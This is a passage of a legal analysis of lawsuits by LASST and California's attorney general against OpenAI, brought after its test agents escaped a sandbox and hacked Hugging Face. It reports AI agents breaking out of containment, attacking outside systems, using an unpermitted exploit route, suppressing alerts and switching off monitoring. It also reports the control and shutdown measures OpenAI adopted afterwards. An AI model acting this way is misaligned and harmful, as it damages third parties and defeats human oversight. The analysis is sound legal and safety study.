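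CDAFA has one special rule about responsibility for another's conduct. If a child hacks a computer, the owner can sue the parent or guardian as though the parent had done it. The comparison with AI is quite close, because a child may know what it is doing while the responsible adult does not. The California legislature has not written an equivalent rule for AI, so OpenAI could argue that it cannot be liable for what its agents knew. This argument is not conclusive, because CDAFA has no special rule for employees either, and courts apply ordinary employment law to them.

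LASST has a strong policy argument. If a company is liable for what its employees knowingly do but not for what its agents do, it can reduce its liability by replacing employees with agents. Above the Law cites a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, *The Phantom Agent*, which argues that courts should judge intent by how a system functions rather than by whether it has a mind. Under that approach, an agent that plans a break-in and recognises it as one might have the knowledge the law requires.

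Accepting this would be a large step for a San Francisco trial judge. The same words in CDAFA define a crime, so the judge's reading could also expose companies to prosecution based on knowledge that no human at the company had. OpenAI could also challenge the evidence, because a model's written reasoning does not always reliably explain why it acted, and remarks by some agents do not prove what all 700 understood. Still, the employee example shows why LASST's position is reasonable. OpenAI gave the agents work that it might once have given to people, and it would probably have had to answer for what they did if people had done it.

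### What AB 316 changes

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in its defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". OpenAI developed and used the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the attack took place more than six months after the law took effect. LASST concludes in its complaint that OpenAI "is thus responsible".

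That conclusion goes further than the law does. A plaintiff first has to prove each element of its claim, such as the knowledge that CDAFA requires. A defence is a reason the defendant should win even if the plaintiff proves them all. AB 316 removes one defence, but the plaintiff must still prove every element. If OpenAI shows that nobody there knew about the hack, it is denying that there was a breach, not asking the court to excuse one because an AI committed it.

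LASST could answer that this is the same excuse in different words, since the agents' acting on their own is why the staff did not know what was happening. That answer has some merit, but if AB 316 prevented companies from denying knowledge, it would make them liable for AI-related offences regardless of what anyone knew, and the lawmakers who passed it did not intend that. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) states that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims and that defendants may present contrary evidence. It also quotes a supporter of the bill, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, as writing that the bill would not make cases easier to prove.

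The committee's main example was a dispute over Air Canada's chatbot, which in 2022 wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. When he asked for the money, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him $812.02 in damages and fees. The committee could not find a case in which this kind of defence had worked, and AB 316 was meant to ensure that it never would.

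According to Constantin, LASST says in its complaint that lawmakers passed AB 316 after warnings that AI could act outside human control. This is partly right, since the committee quoted a warning about "catastrophic or existential" risks, but it also discussed self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and chatbots. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, shows that she was concerned about AI that had encouraged children to harm themselves. Lawmakers were not thinking mainly of an attack on another company's servers, although their definition of AI is broad enough to cover such a case.

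Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, accepted the bill's aim but opposed it because they feared courts would use it to exclude any evidence about how an AI system worked. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records that the Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence would remain available. The final law allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Baker Botts, a law firm, therefore describes AB 316 as narrow and stresses that it does not create strict liability. The firm also thinks courts would probably have rejected the autonomy defence without the law.

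Under these exceptions, OpenAI could point to the flaw in Artifactory, the weaknesses in Hugging Face's software and the users who exposed their credentials. That might reduce what OpenAI had to pay in a claim for damages. The argument is less useful here because LASST wants an injunction, and a court cannot divide an order against hacking by fault.

 

Alston & Bird advises companies to keep records that show which risks they knew about and whether an agent's unauthorised conduct was foreseeable. For ExploitGym, some of that evidence is public. According to the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the paper that introduced the test came out on 11 May, and OpenAI staff were among its sixteen authors. The paper reported that GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had captured 210 of the hidden strings, but that only 120 counted because the model had used a different flaw for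 the other 90. Those agents were still attacking their assigned programs, not other companies, but OpenAI would find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected agents to ignore the permitted route.

This evidence has limited value for LASST, however, because CDAFA requires proof of what OpenAI actually knew, and foreseeability concerns only what a reasonable person would have expected. The paper would be strong evidence in a negligence case. Here, it mainly helps LASST argue that OpenAI's staff understood the risk when they restarted the tests.

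AB 316 may also not apply to LASST. The law covers an AI that "is alleged to have caused a harm to the plaintiff", and the agents did not touch LASST's computers. LASST's harm is the staff time it spent responding to the hack. LASST has a reasonable argument that this qualifies, because the law does not define harm or require it to be direct, and the California Supreme Court accepted in the Aetna case that diverted staff time can be a real injury. OpenAI can reply that lawmakers had in mind people injured by an AI, not organisations that chose to respond to somebody else's injury.

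Whether AB 316 applies may make little difference. If it does not, OpenAI could argue that its agents acted autonomously, but that defence is not known to have succeeded before. LASST has to prove knowledge either way.

### The federal hacking law and the lawyers' views

Most of the lawyers who wrote about the hack in July and August discussed the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), not CDAFA. The CFAA is generally harder to use against OpenAI because its main offences require a person to access a computer intentionally, not just knowingly. LASST could have tried to base its UCL claim on the CFAA, but it would have had to prove more and would have given OpenAI an argument for moving the case to federal court.

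Zick (2026) argues in *When AI Becomes The Hacker* that the intent requirement is a serious obstacle, because no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Zick thinks negligence may be a better fit, since OpenAI chose to disable its filters and test powerful models in an environment that could not contain them. Above the Law says that OpenAI's own announcement describes nearly every element of a CFAA offence, and that the agents were undoubtedly trying to get into Hugging Face. But it also says OpenAI has a very good case that it is not criminally responsible, because it never told the models to attack Hugging Face and had tried to contain them.

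Both pieces appeared in July, before OpenAI disclosed most of the warning signs. Those disclosures weaken Above the Law's view that the test did not look criminally reckless. They weaken Zick's point less, since ignoring a warning is still different from intending the result.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that OpenAI could be liable under a part of the CFAA that covers recklessly causing damage, because it ran a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a connection to the outside world. But recklessness applies only to the damage. The passage they quote also requires that the defendant accessed the computer intentionally, so LASST's central problem would remain in a slightly different form.

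Cohen and colleagues cite two cases in which defendants faced liability for software that did more than they had wanted. In *United States v. Morris*, an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche*, a court allowed a CFAA claim over a remote update that had caused unintended damage to a car's system. Neither case is very close to OpenAI's. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to the cars, but both misjudged the consequences. OpenAI had set up a sandbox to prevent access to outside computers.

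A more recent case does involve an AI agent and both hacking laws. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop on a customer's behalf, for entering password-protected customer accounts. The customers had agreed to this, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. Alston & Bird reports that the court found Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims and granted a preliminary injunction. The injunction was on hold in July 2026 while Perplexity appealed. The court applied existing law to the agent and did not ask whether a human had directed each visit.

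That helps LASST argue that computer crime law still applies when software makes the decisions. It does little to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, because Perplexity had built Comet to enter those accounts and continued after Amazon objected. Hugging Face could not have sent OpenAI a similar objection during the attack, since neither company had worked out that the agents were OpenAI's.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise enforcement of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) against people who use AI to break into computers. As Alston & Bird notes, the order created no new offences, so a prosecutor would still have to prove the intent that the CFAA requires.

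Other commentators would put less weight on what the agents or staff were thinking. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, rejects "AI went rogue" as the lesson of the breach. Porcaro proposes treating advanced AI as ultrahazardous, which can bring strict liability, the standard LASST wanted for risky pathogen research. A strict liability or negligence claim would avoid the dispute over knowledge, but Hugging Face is much better placed than LASST to bring one.

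## The unfair-practice claim and the order LASST wants

LASST can win the case even if it loses the argument about what OpenAI knew. The UCL bans unfair business practices as well as unlawful ones, and none of the tests that California courts use for unfairness requires proof of the defendant's knowledge. Carelessness in testing a dangerous model might be enough. But the courts disagree about what "unfair" means. Parts of the order LASST wants are also very vague, and the clearest part might not cover a repeat of the July hack.

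### What counts as unfair

The UCL does not define "unfair." In *Cel-Tech*, a 1999 case about mobile phone sales, the California Supreme Court adopted a strict definition for disputes between competitors, under which the conduct must harm competition or come close to breaking antitrust law. LASST and OpenAI are not competitors, and for disputes outside that category the state's appeal courts have developed three tests.

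Under the oldest test for unfairness, called the balancing test, the judge weighs the usefulness of the defendant's conduct against the harm to its victims. Some appeal courts thought this left too much to the individual judge, so they require the conduct to violate a public policy contained in a specific statute, regulation or constitutional provision. Lawyers call this the tethering test. Other courts have borrowed the FTC's test from federal law, which requires that the conduct do consumers substantial harm that they could not reasonably have avoided, and that its benefits to consumers or competition not outweigh the harm.

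The California Supreme Court acknowledged this disagreement in 2020, in a case about a mortgage payment service called Nationwide Biweekly, but did not resolve it. A trial judge can therefore choose which appeals court decisions to follow. The Supreme Court also held that the parties to a UCL case have no right to a jury, so one judge would both choose the test and apply it to OpenAI.

### Who pays for OpenAI's tests

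LASST accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", in a passage Lotz quotes. In other words, OpenAI saved the time and money a safer test environment would have required, and outsiders bore the harm. Hugging Face had to fight off the intruders and replace its credentials, and other organisations now have another reason to spend money on security.

As evidence, LASST cites a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to "make cyber defense an immediate leadership priority". LASST argues that OpenAI was telling others to prepare for attacks when its own agents had just carried one out.

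This point works well as rhetoric but is weaker as evidence. The advice is sensible, and organisations would need it even if OpenAI's tests were perfectly safe, because criminals also use AI. OpenAI also does not put the whole burden on others. Its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require AI developers, businesses that host or offer AI models, and the people who use them to secure the systems they control. The paper may help LASST a little, since OpenAI would find it awkward to support such a duty in public and deny in court that it had one.

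Under the balancing test, much depends on how the judge describes the conduct. OpenAI would describe it as research into how well AI can hack, which is plainly useful. It wrote in its policy paper that it reduced the safeguards "to allow for full testing of cyber risks". LASST would say that OpenAI ran those tests in an environment that agents had already escaped from, and restarted them two days after finding a serious break-in.

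LASST's description seems fairer, because LASST is not asking the court to ban hacking tests altogether. On that view, the only benefit to weigh is what OpenAI gained by testing in early July instead of waiting for a safer environment. A few weeks seem unlikely to have mattered much. OpenAI's better argument is that the harm was limited, since Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. LASST could reply that this was partly luck.

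The tethering test is harder for LASST to meet, though LASST has an obvious policy to cite. The California legislature said at the start of CDAFA that it wanted to protect people, businesses and public bodies from unauthorised access to their computers. Running tests that repeatedly expose other people's computers to hacking arguably violates that policy, whether or not anyone knew about a particular break-in. AB 316 adds a policy that companies should not escape responsibility because an AI acted autonomously.

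OpenAI can object that lawmakers deliberately limited CDAFA to people who act knowingly, and that LASST is using the word "unfair" to remove that limit. The objection is serious because a plaintiff could otherwise recast almost any failed "unlawful" claim as an "unfair" one. But under the *Cel-Tech* rule, CDAFA would protect OpenAI only if it barred the unfairness claim or clearly permitted careless testing, and it does neither.

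Under the FTC's test, the main dispute would be whether the victims could have avoided the harm. OpenAI could argue that better security at Hugging Face would have kept the agents out, which is roughly the advice in its letter. LASST would answer that nobody should have to buy protection against another company's experiments. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the state's case against OpenAI, contains much the same argument about who should bear the cost.

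That answer is persuasive for the millions of people who use Hugging Face, who had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests or how Hugging Face protected its servers. It is less persuasive for Hugging Face itself, which could have fixed some of the weaknesses. Courts also developed these legal tests largely in cases about how businesses treat their customers, while LASST is complaining about research that harmed outsiders. The UCL's wording is broad enough to cover that complaint, but LASST would be asking the judge to apply the tests to an unfamiliar kind of case.

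### The three orders

Lotz quotes the three main prohibitions that LASST wants, and Bot Mutiny gives a longer version of the one on hacking.

| What LASST wants the court to forbid | What OpenAI could not do in practice |
|---|---|
| "Knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, directly or through AI agents | Hack other people's computers, or knowingly let agents do so, in tests or in products |
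| "Engaging in unlawful or unfair business practices" | Breach the UCL in any way, even in its advertising or employment practices |
| "Knowingly employing an unfair business practice that threatens serious harm on the public" | Run a dangerous test or release a dangerous model, if it knows enough about the danger and a court considers the practice unfair |

The order on hacking is the most important and the clearest. It covers agents that OpenAI develops, deploys, modifies or uses, so it applies well beyond internal tests. It would cover an agent that a customer runs to book travel or write software, because OpenAI developed that agent. OpenAI would break the order if it learned that such an agent was getting into other companies' systems without permission and let it continue.

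But the word "knowingly" causes the same trouble here as in the CDAFA claim. If the court had issued this order in June 2026 and the July hack had then happened as it did, OpenAI would have said that it did not know its agents were inside Hugging Face until 20 July, after the attack was over. Unless the court had already decided that an agent's knowledge counts as the company's, or that the earlier warnings were enough, OpenAI might not have broken the order.

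LASST may have used the word because CDAFA does, and an order that follows the statute is easier to justify. It could have asked instead for an order forbidding OpenAI from running hacking tests without adequate containment, which would apply regardless of what anyone knew. The order against unfair practices might cover such tests, but only after another argument about what "unfair" means.

### Why LASST seeks no money

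LASST could not have recovered damages under the UCL, and OpenAI took no money from LASST that a court could order returned. LASST also could not have asked for whatever OpenAI saved by cutting corners. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), a broker sued for the winning bidder's profits on an arms deal, alleging that the bidder's bribes had cost the broker its commission. The California Supreme Court refused because the profits had never belonged to the broker.

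A negligence claim could in theory allow damages, but LASST would be unlikely to win. In 2019 the same court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak in Los Angeles could not sue in negligence for lost income alone. LASST's loss is also purely financial, and it is further removed from the accident than those businesses' losses were from the leak.

Other plaintiffs can seek more remedies. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) was filed on behalf of a 34-year-old Californian who alleges that OpenAI's conduct nearly killed him. He wants damages and an order for "reasonable safeguards" to protect other users.

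Money would do little for LASST's purpose anyway. Even if it could recover the value of dozens of hours of staff time, the sum would be trivial to OpenAI. Whitmer wants to change how companies develop AI. Sunil says the lawsuit seeks to require such changes, but the three prohibitions do not name any safeguard that OpenAI must adopt. They leave OpenAI to choose its own methods and face the consequences if its agents break in somewhere again.

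Those consequences would be fairly small in money terms. California courts can fine a party up to $1,000 for each act of contempt. The UCL allows a further penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction, though only public officials can sue for it. If a court treated each of the 700 agents in the July attack as a separate violation, the UCL penalty would be at most $4.2 million. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it restructured.

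The threat of a contempt hearing might worry OpenAI more. LASST could bring the company back before the same judge, demand an explanation and ask for a stricter order, all without starting a new case. But it could use the order only against OpenAI, so any change in other AI developers' methods would have to come from fear of being sued next.

### Whether it is likely to happen again

California courts do not grant injunctions to punish past conduct. In *Madrid v. Perot Systems* (2005), a California appeals court rejected a UCL injunction against companies accused of helping to manipulate the state's electricity market, because the plaintiff had not shown that the conduct was likely to recur. LASST therefore needs to show that OpenAI's agents are likely to break into other people's computers again.

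Besides the RubyGems attack in May, the complaint relies on attacks on Australian government websites, according to Constantin. In one of the Australian incidents, which Bot Mutiny dates to June, an agent got into a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. A later complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits adds an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library.

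These incidents show that Hugging Face was not an isolated case. But they happened in May and June, before OpenAI made its main safety changes, so they are better evidence of how OpenAI used to run its tests than of how it runs them now. Even so, OpenAI could not prove that the incidents had stopped by pointing to a few months without public reports, because the public learned about the Medicare incident only in September. OpenAI has also told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though not every loss of control is a break-in.

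OpenAI began to tighten its controls in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, sets out plans to secure its research environments and monitor more of its models' written reasoning, and discloses early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was restricting network access and permissions across its research systems and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

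LASST's best evidence is probably what happened in September, after those changes. A research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The pause was in force when LASST sued on 29 September.

Both sides can use this episode. It shows that a model could still get out after OpenAI had strengthened its controls. But reaching the internet is much less serious than hacking a company, and OpenAI reacted far more cautiously than in July, when it restarted its tests after two days. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month because of safety problems. Sunil quotes its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, saying the model fell short on "scope and authorization", which is close to what went wrong at Hugging Face. Still, OpenAI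 found the problem in its own tests.

The larger changes came after the lawsuit. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training, as Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, under 9 November. On 18 November, the company described a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's strongest models now also test the containment continually.

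Ending internet access, which sounds like the most important of these changes, might not have prevented the July hack. OpenAI ran ExploitGym as a test, not as training. The agents also escaped from a sandbox that was already supposed to keep them offline, and a rule against internet access depends on that kind of containment working.

Faster detection and shutdown would probably have made more difference. OpenAI's new system automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). In July an agent reached the internet about three days before others began taking data from Hugging Face's servers. If OpenAI had had a working system like this for its tests, it could have stopped them in time and would not have had to rely on the judgment of on-call staff, who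 had decided in June to let a suspicious test continue.

LASST seems to have enough to get past a demurrer, but the result at trial is harder to predict. If OpenAI could show a year or more without a break-in and produce its monitoring records, the judge might see no need for an order. But a defendant's promise to reform does not automatically prevent an injunction. OpenAI adopted these rules voluntarily and could drop them if a competitor got ahead, which is a reason to make some of them binding.

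LASST might recover legal fees even if OpenAI's reforms made an injunction unnecessary. California courts can award fees to a plaintiff whose lawsuit led the defendant to change its behaviour without a judgment. The plaintiff must have made a reasonable attempt to settle before suing, and must show that the suit had merit and was a substantial reason for the change. LASST would struggle to show that its suit was a substantial reason, because OpenAI had already begun its reforms and was also under pressure from regulators, a second escape and a great deal of bad publicity.

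### Whether OpenAI would know what to do

An injunction has to make clear what it forbids, because a party that violates it risks being held in contempt. California courts are wary of orders that simply tell someone to obey the law. In *City of Redlands v. County of San Bernardino* (2002), a case about environmental reviews, an appeals court objected that such an order could expose a party to contempt for a future violation unrelated to the original dispute.

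LASST's request to forbid all "unlawful or unfair business practices" has this problem. A misleading advertisement for ChatGPT could put OpenAI in contempt of an order about hacking. The request about practices that threaten "serious harm" is narrower, but OpenAI could not know in advance what it covered because courts disagree about what is unfair. A judge would probably refuse or rewrite both requests. The order on hacking has a better chance because it deals with the kind of conduct the case is about.

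Florida's case against OpenAI has a similar mixture of requests. According to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the state wants a court to make OpenAI comply with Florida's law on unfair and deceptive practices. EPIC says the state also wants specific restrictions, such as a ban on collecting children's data without notice and parental consent. A court could check fairly easily whether OpenAI had obtained that consent.

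LASST could ask for an equally concrete order. A hypothetical order might forbid OpenAI from running hacking tests with reduced safeguards on any system that has a direct or indirect path to the internet. It might also require an automatic shutdown when an agent gets out, an independent review before the tests resume, and prompt notice to anyone whose computers the agent has entered. LASST could prove a breach from OpenAI's logs, without finding out what anyone had known. Restarting the tests on 7 July without a review would have violated such an order, even if no agent had reached Hugging Face.

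OpenAI has already accepted much of this in principle. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day before LASST sued, says that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to develop this documentation into full safety cases, the detailed arguments that aviation and nuclear power companies use to show that a system is safe, but warns that such arguments are difficult to make rigorous for AI. Still, it could hardly claim that a court order to document its precautions was unreasonable.

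A detailed order can go out of date quickly, and engineers may follow its wording while missing the danger. An order in June that only banned direct internet access would have been useless, because the ExploitGym agents were already not supposed to have any. Judges may also hesitate to manage an AI laboratory. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a California appeals court agreed that a judge could decline to enforce nursing home staffing levels through the UCL, because doing so would have meant taking over a regulator's work. California has no regulator that licenses AI tests, so the comparison is imperfect, but a judge might still prefer to leave the technical rules to lawmakers.

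LASST's simpler approach also has a procedural advantage. In California, an appeal normally suspends an order that requires a party to take new action, but not one that only forbids something. OpenAI could therefore delay an order to install new safeguards, perhaps for years, by appealing it, but would have to obey a ban on hacking during an appeal unless a court suspended the ban.

LASST does not have to choose yet, because its complaint also includes a standard request for "any other relief deemed just and proper", as Bot Mutiny reports. It could propose specific safeguards later, and would be much better able to do so once it had seen OpenAI's internal records and knew which precautions had failed.

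## OpenAI's response and California's own lawsuit

OpenAI has said little in public about LASST's lawsuit. The day after LASST filed it, a spokesperson told CNBC that the Hugging Face hack was serious and that the company had responded to it, but called the suit "completely without merit". In the statement, which Constantin quotes, OpenAI did not say whether it objects to LASST's standing, account of the facts or reading of the law. Seven weeks later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court over the same hack.

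### Where LASST's case stands

News reports up to early December 2026 mention no judge, hearing date, demurrer or ruling in LASST's case, and no attempt to move it to federal court. The court's docket may contain filings that journalists have not covered.

The lack of news is unsurprising. In California, a plaintiff has 60 days to serve (formally deliver) its complaint, and the defendant then has 30 days to respond. If LASST took the full 60 days, OpenAI's response would not be due until about 28 December. Lawyers who plan a demurrer must first discuss the complaint's defects with the other side, which can add another 30 days. The deadline for moving a case to federal court also runs from service, so OpenAI may still have that option.

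OpenAI already faces many other cases in California. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a group of them. The courts have combined many of the suits by people who say ChatGPT harmed them into one proceeding, number 5431. LASST's case has little in common with those, because it concerns OpenAI's research rather than conversations with users.

The state's case is a much closer match. California's court rules require parties to tell the court about related cases, including those that arise from the same events, and one judge may then hear both cases. There are no reports yet that anyone has linked the two cases.

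### What California alleges

Bonta filed the state's complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on Monday 16 November, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The plaintiff is formally the People of the State of California. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, as in LASST's case, plus 100 unnamed parties. Californian plaintiffs often include unnamed defendants so they can add people or companies later.

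California Attorney General Bonta gives much the same account of the hack as LASST, but rejects the popular description of it, which he calls "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok". He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to test in a flawed environment models that it knew were dangerous.

EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that he also alleges OpenAI's agents had earlier uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, the software distributor, in May and June. RubyGems suspended new registrations from 12 to 16 May, and its administrators removed more than 500 packages. Agents also allegedly made about 17,000 edits to a site called DseWiki in the same months. So at least one outside organisation was visibly dealing with the agents' activity eight weeks before OpenAI restarted its cyber tests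 on 7 July. That does not show that anyone at OpenAI had heard about it, or that RubyGems knew whose agents they were.

The state's complaint appears wrong, or at least incomplete, about how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company about the attack, but by OpenAI's account, its own responders made the connection. The discrepancy does not help OpenAI much, since in either version it failed to notice the attack while it was happening.

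### Misleading the public

Bonta sues under the UCL, as LASST does, but he also accuses OpenAI of deception. OpenAI had told customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. Bonta alleges that it was breaking its own policies and continued despite evidence that the sandboxes could not contain the models. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), one of those policies is the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Bonta says the framework called for continuous, robust monitoring that OpenAI never put in place.

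Bonta can bring that claim under the UCL's ban on fraudulent practices, which covers any practice likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. He can compare what OpenAI said about its tests with how it ran them, without having to establish who knew that agents were inside Hugging Face, which is the hardest question in LASST's case.

OpenAI will probably answer that its statements described its general approach and did not guarantee that nothing would go wrong. It can also point to its own warnings. Bonta notes that OpenAI has talked about the risk of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which makes it less obvious that the company falsely reassured people. Much depends on the exact wording of its statements, because a promise of constant oversight is easier to disprove than a promise to take safety seriously.

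### Public nuisance

The state's other claim is that OpenAI is a public nuisance. Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance is something that harms health or interferes with people's use of their property, and it is public if it affects a considerable number of people. Traditional examples include a polluted river or a blocked road.

California's courts have applied the idea broadly. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for home interiors when they knew it was dangerous. The cities and counties that brought the case did not have to trace each company's paint to particular houses. The companies later settled for $305 million. Bonta can similarly argue that OpenAI knowingly exposed the public to dangerous models, regardless of which computers the agents attacked.

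But the lead paint was still on people's walls when that case went to trial, whereas the attack on Hugging Face ended in July. The remaining risk is another attack, which Bonta describes very broadly as a threat to any product or service that relies on a computer or the internet. A judge might hesitate to call something a nuisance when it poses only a slight threat spread across nearly everyone. In 2021 a judge in Orange County rejected a nuisance claim against opioid makers, whose products had done far more harm than OpenAI's agents have. The UCL claim therefore seems safer than the nuisance claim.

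### The 80 losses of control and the subpoenas

OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times is the most striking evidence in Bonta's complaint, although his press release says "at least 80", according to Headwaters Wire. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted. It might include both an agent that briefly opened a forbidden web page and the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. Still, OpenAI gave the figure itself, and a court can generally use a party's own statements against it.

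Bonta says OpenAI refused to give him details of all the incidents it knows about. He had served an investigative subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). By his account, OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" and responded with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, treats this alleged obstruction as a central part of the lawsuit.

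OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office. Less than seven weeks passed between the September subpoena and the lawsuit, a short time to search the records of thousands of agents. But OpenAI's blog is already public, and if Bonta's description is accurate, the company had given him very little about its staff's internal discussions, which both he and LASST most need to see.

### What the state wants

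Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and end the alleged nuisance. He also wants OpenAI's profits from the practices he considers illegal, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the UCL.

The size of the penalty would depend mostly on how the judge counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted once, the maximum for the two OpenAI organisations together would be $400,000. Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions by the attackers, and counting each of those would raise the maximum to $88 million. The deception claim could be far more expensive. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, after the trial judge had counted individual communications. By a similar method, a million misleading messages to OpenAI's customers could in theory cost it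 $5 billion. But judges have wide discretion over the amount for each violation and must consider how serious and deliberate the conduct was.

The profits are harder to estimate. A 2023 California law lets the attorney general claim them in UCL cases, which LASST cannot do. But OpenAI was not selling the research model that did most of the damage, so Bonta would have to connect the unsafe tests, or the statements about them, to money OpenAI made from other products.

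OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that Bonta seemed to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had published detailed reports on the hack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

This argument is stronger on fairness than on law. If other companies also run unsafe tests, that may be a reason to sue them too. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits did so the same month, with LASST and Gerstein Harrow among their lawyers. OpenAI's improvements matter more, but even if they led a court to deny an injunction, OpenAI could still face penalties for its earlier conduct.

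Bonta has already tried to answer that point. According to Boone, he cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. He also cites its finding a month later that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing both findings, but they make it harder to argue that better monitoring has solved the problem.

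### How the two cases compare

| | LASST | California |
|---|---|---|
| Right to sue | Must prove that the hack cost it staff time | Needs no injury of its own |
| What OpenAI must have known | For the CDAFA claim, that it was accessing other people's computers or causing that access; nothing for the unfairness claim | For nuisance, probably that its tests were dangerous; nothing for the deception claim |
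| Money | Legal fees only | Penalties and profits |
| Main order sought | No knowing access to computers without permission | An end to the nuisance and changes to OpenAI's practices |
| Access to evidence | Published reports, then documents and testimony through the lawsuit | The same, plus subpoenas before suing |

The state's biggest advantage is standing. OpenAI will have to defend its conduct because it cannot end Bonta's case by questioning how anyone spent their working hours.

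Both plaintiffs use the word "knowingly", but they differ on what OpenAI knew. LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed someone else's computers, while Bonta alleges that it knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta also says that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" the signs of an escape. The disabled filters and the quick restart in July already support much of Bonta's version.

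The gap in evidence should narrow if LASST's case survives. A plaintiff in California can start demanding documents soon after serving its complaint, although OpenAI could ask the judge to delay this until after a demurrer. State law restricts what officials may disclose from an investigation, so Bonta's office cannot simply pass on what it has. LASST could ask OpenAI for whatever the company gave the state, including any list behind the figure of 80.

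### Florida's faster route

Neither California case is likely to reach trial soon, but Florida has sought a faster remedy. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, accusing them of hiding ChatGPT's dangers from the public, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. On 28 September, the day before LASST sued, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that it would stop the company from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors.

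A temporary injunction applies while a case is pending. To get one, a party normally has to show early on that it will probably win and that waiting for a trial would cause harm that money could not repair. Florida's request is also much broader than LASST's, since it would restrict the development of models whether or not they hack anyone. OpenAI could object that a Florida judge should not supervise research in San Francisco. But if the request succeeded, OpenAI would need outside safeguards before building new models, whereas LASST's order would let it choose its own.

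Bonta could also seek a preliminary injunction, and would have a better chance than LASST of getting one. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that if a public body will probably win a case under a law that provides for injunctions, courts presume that waiting would harm the public more than the order would harm the defendant. Private plaintiffs do not get that presumption.

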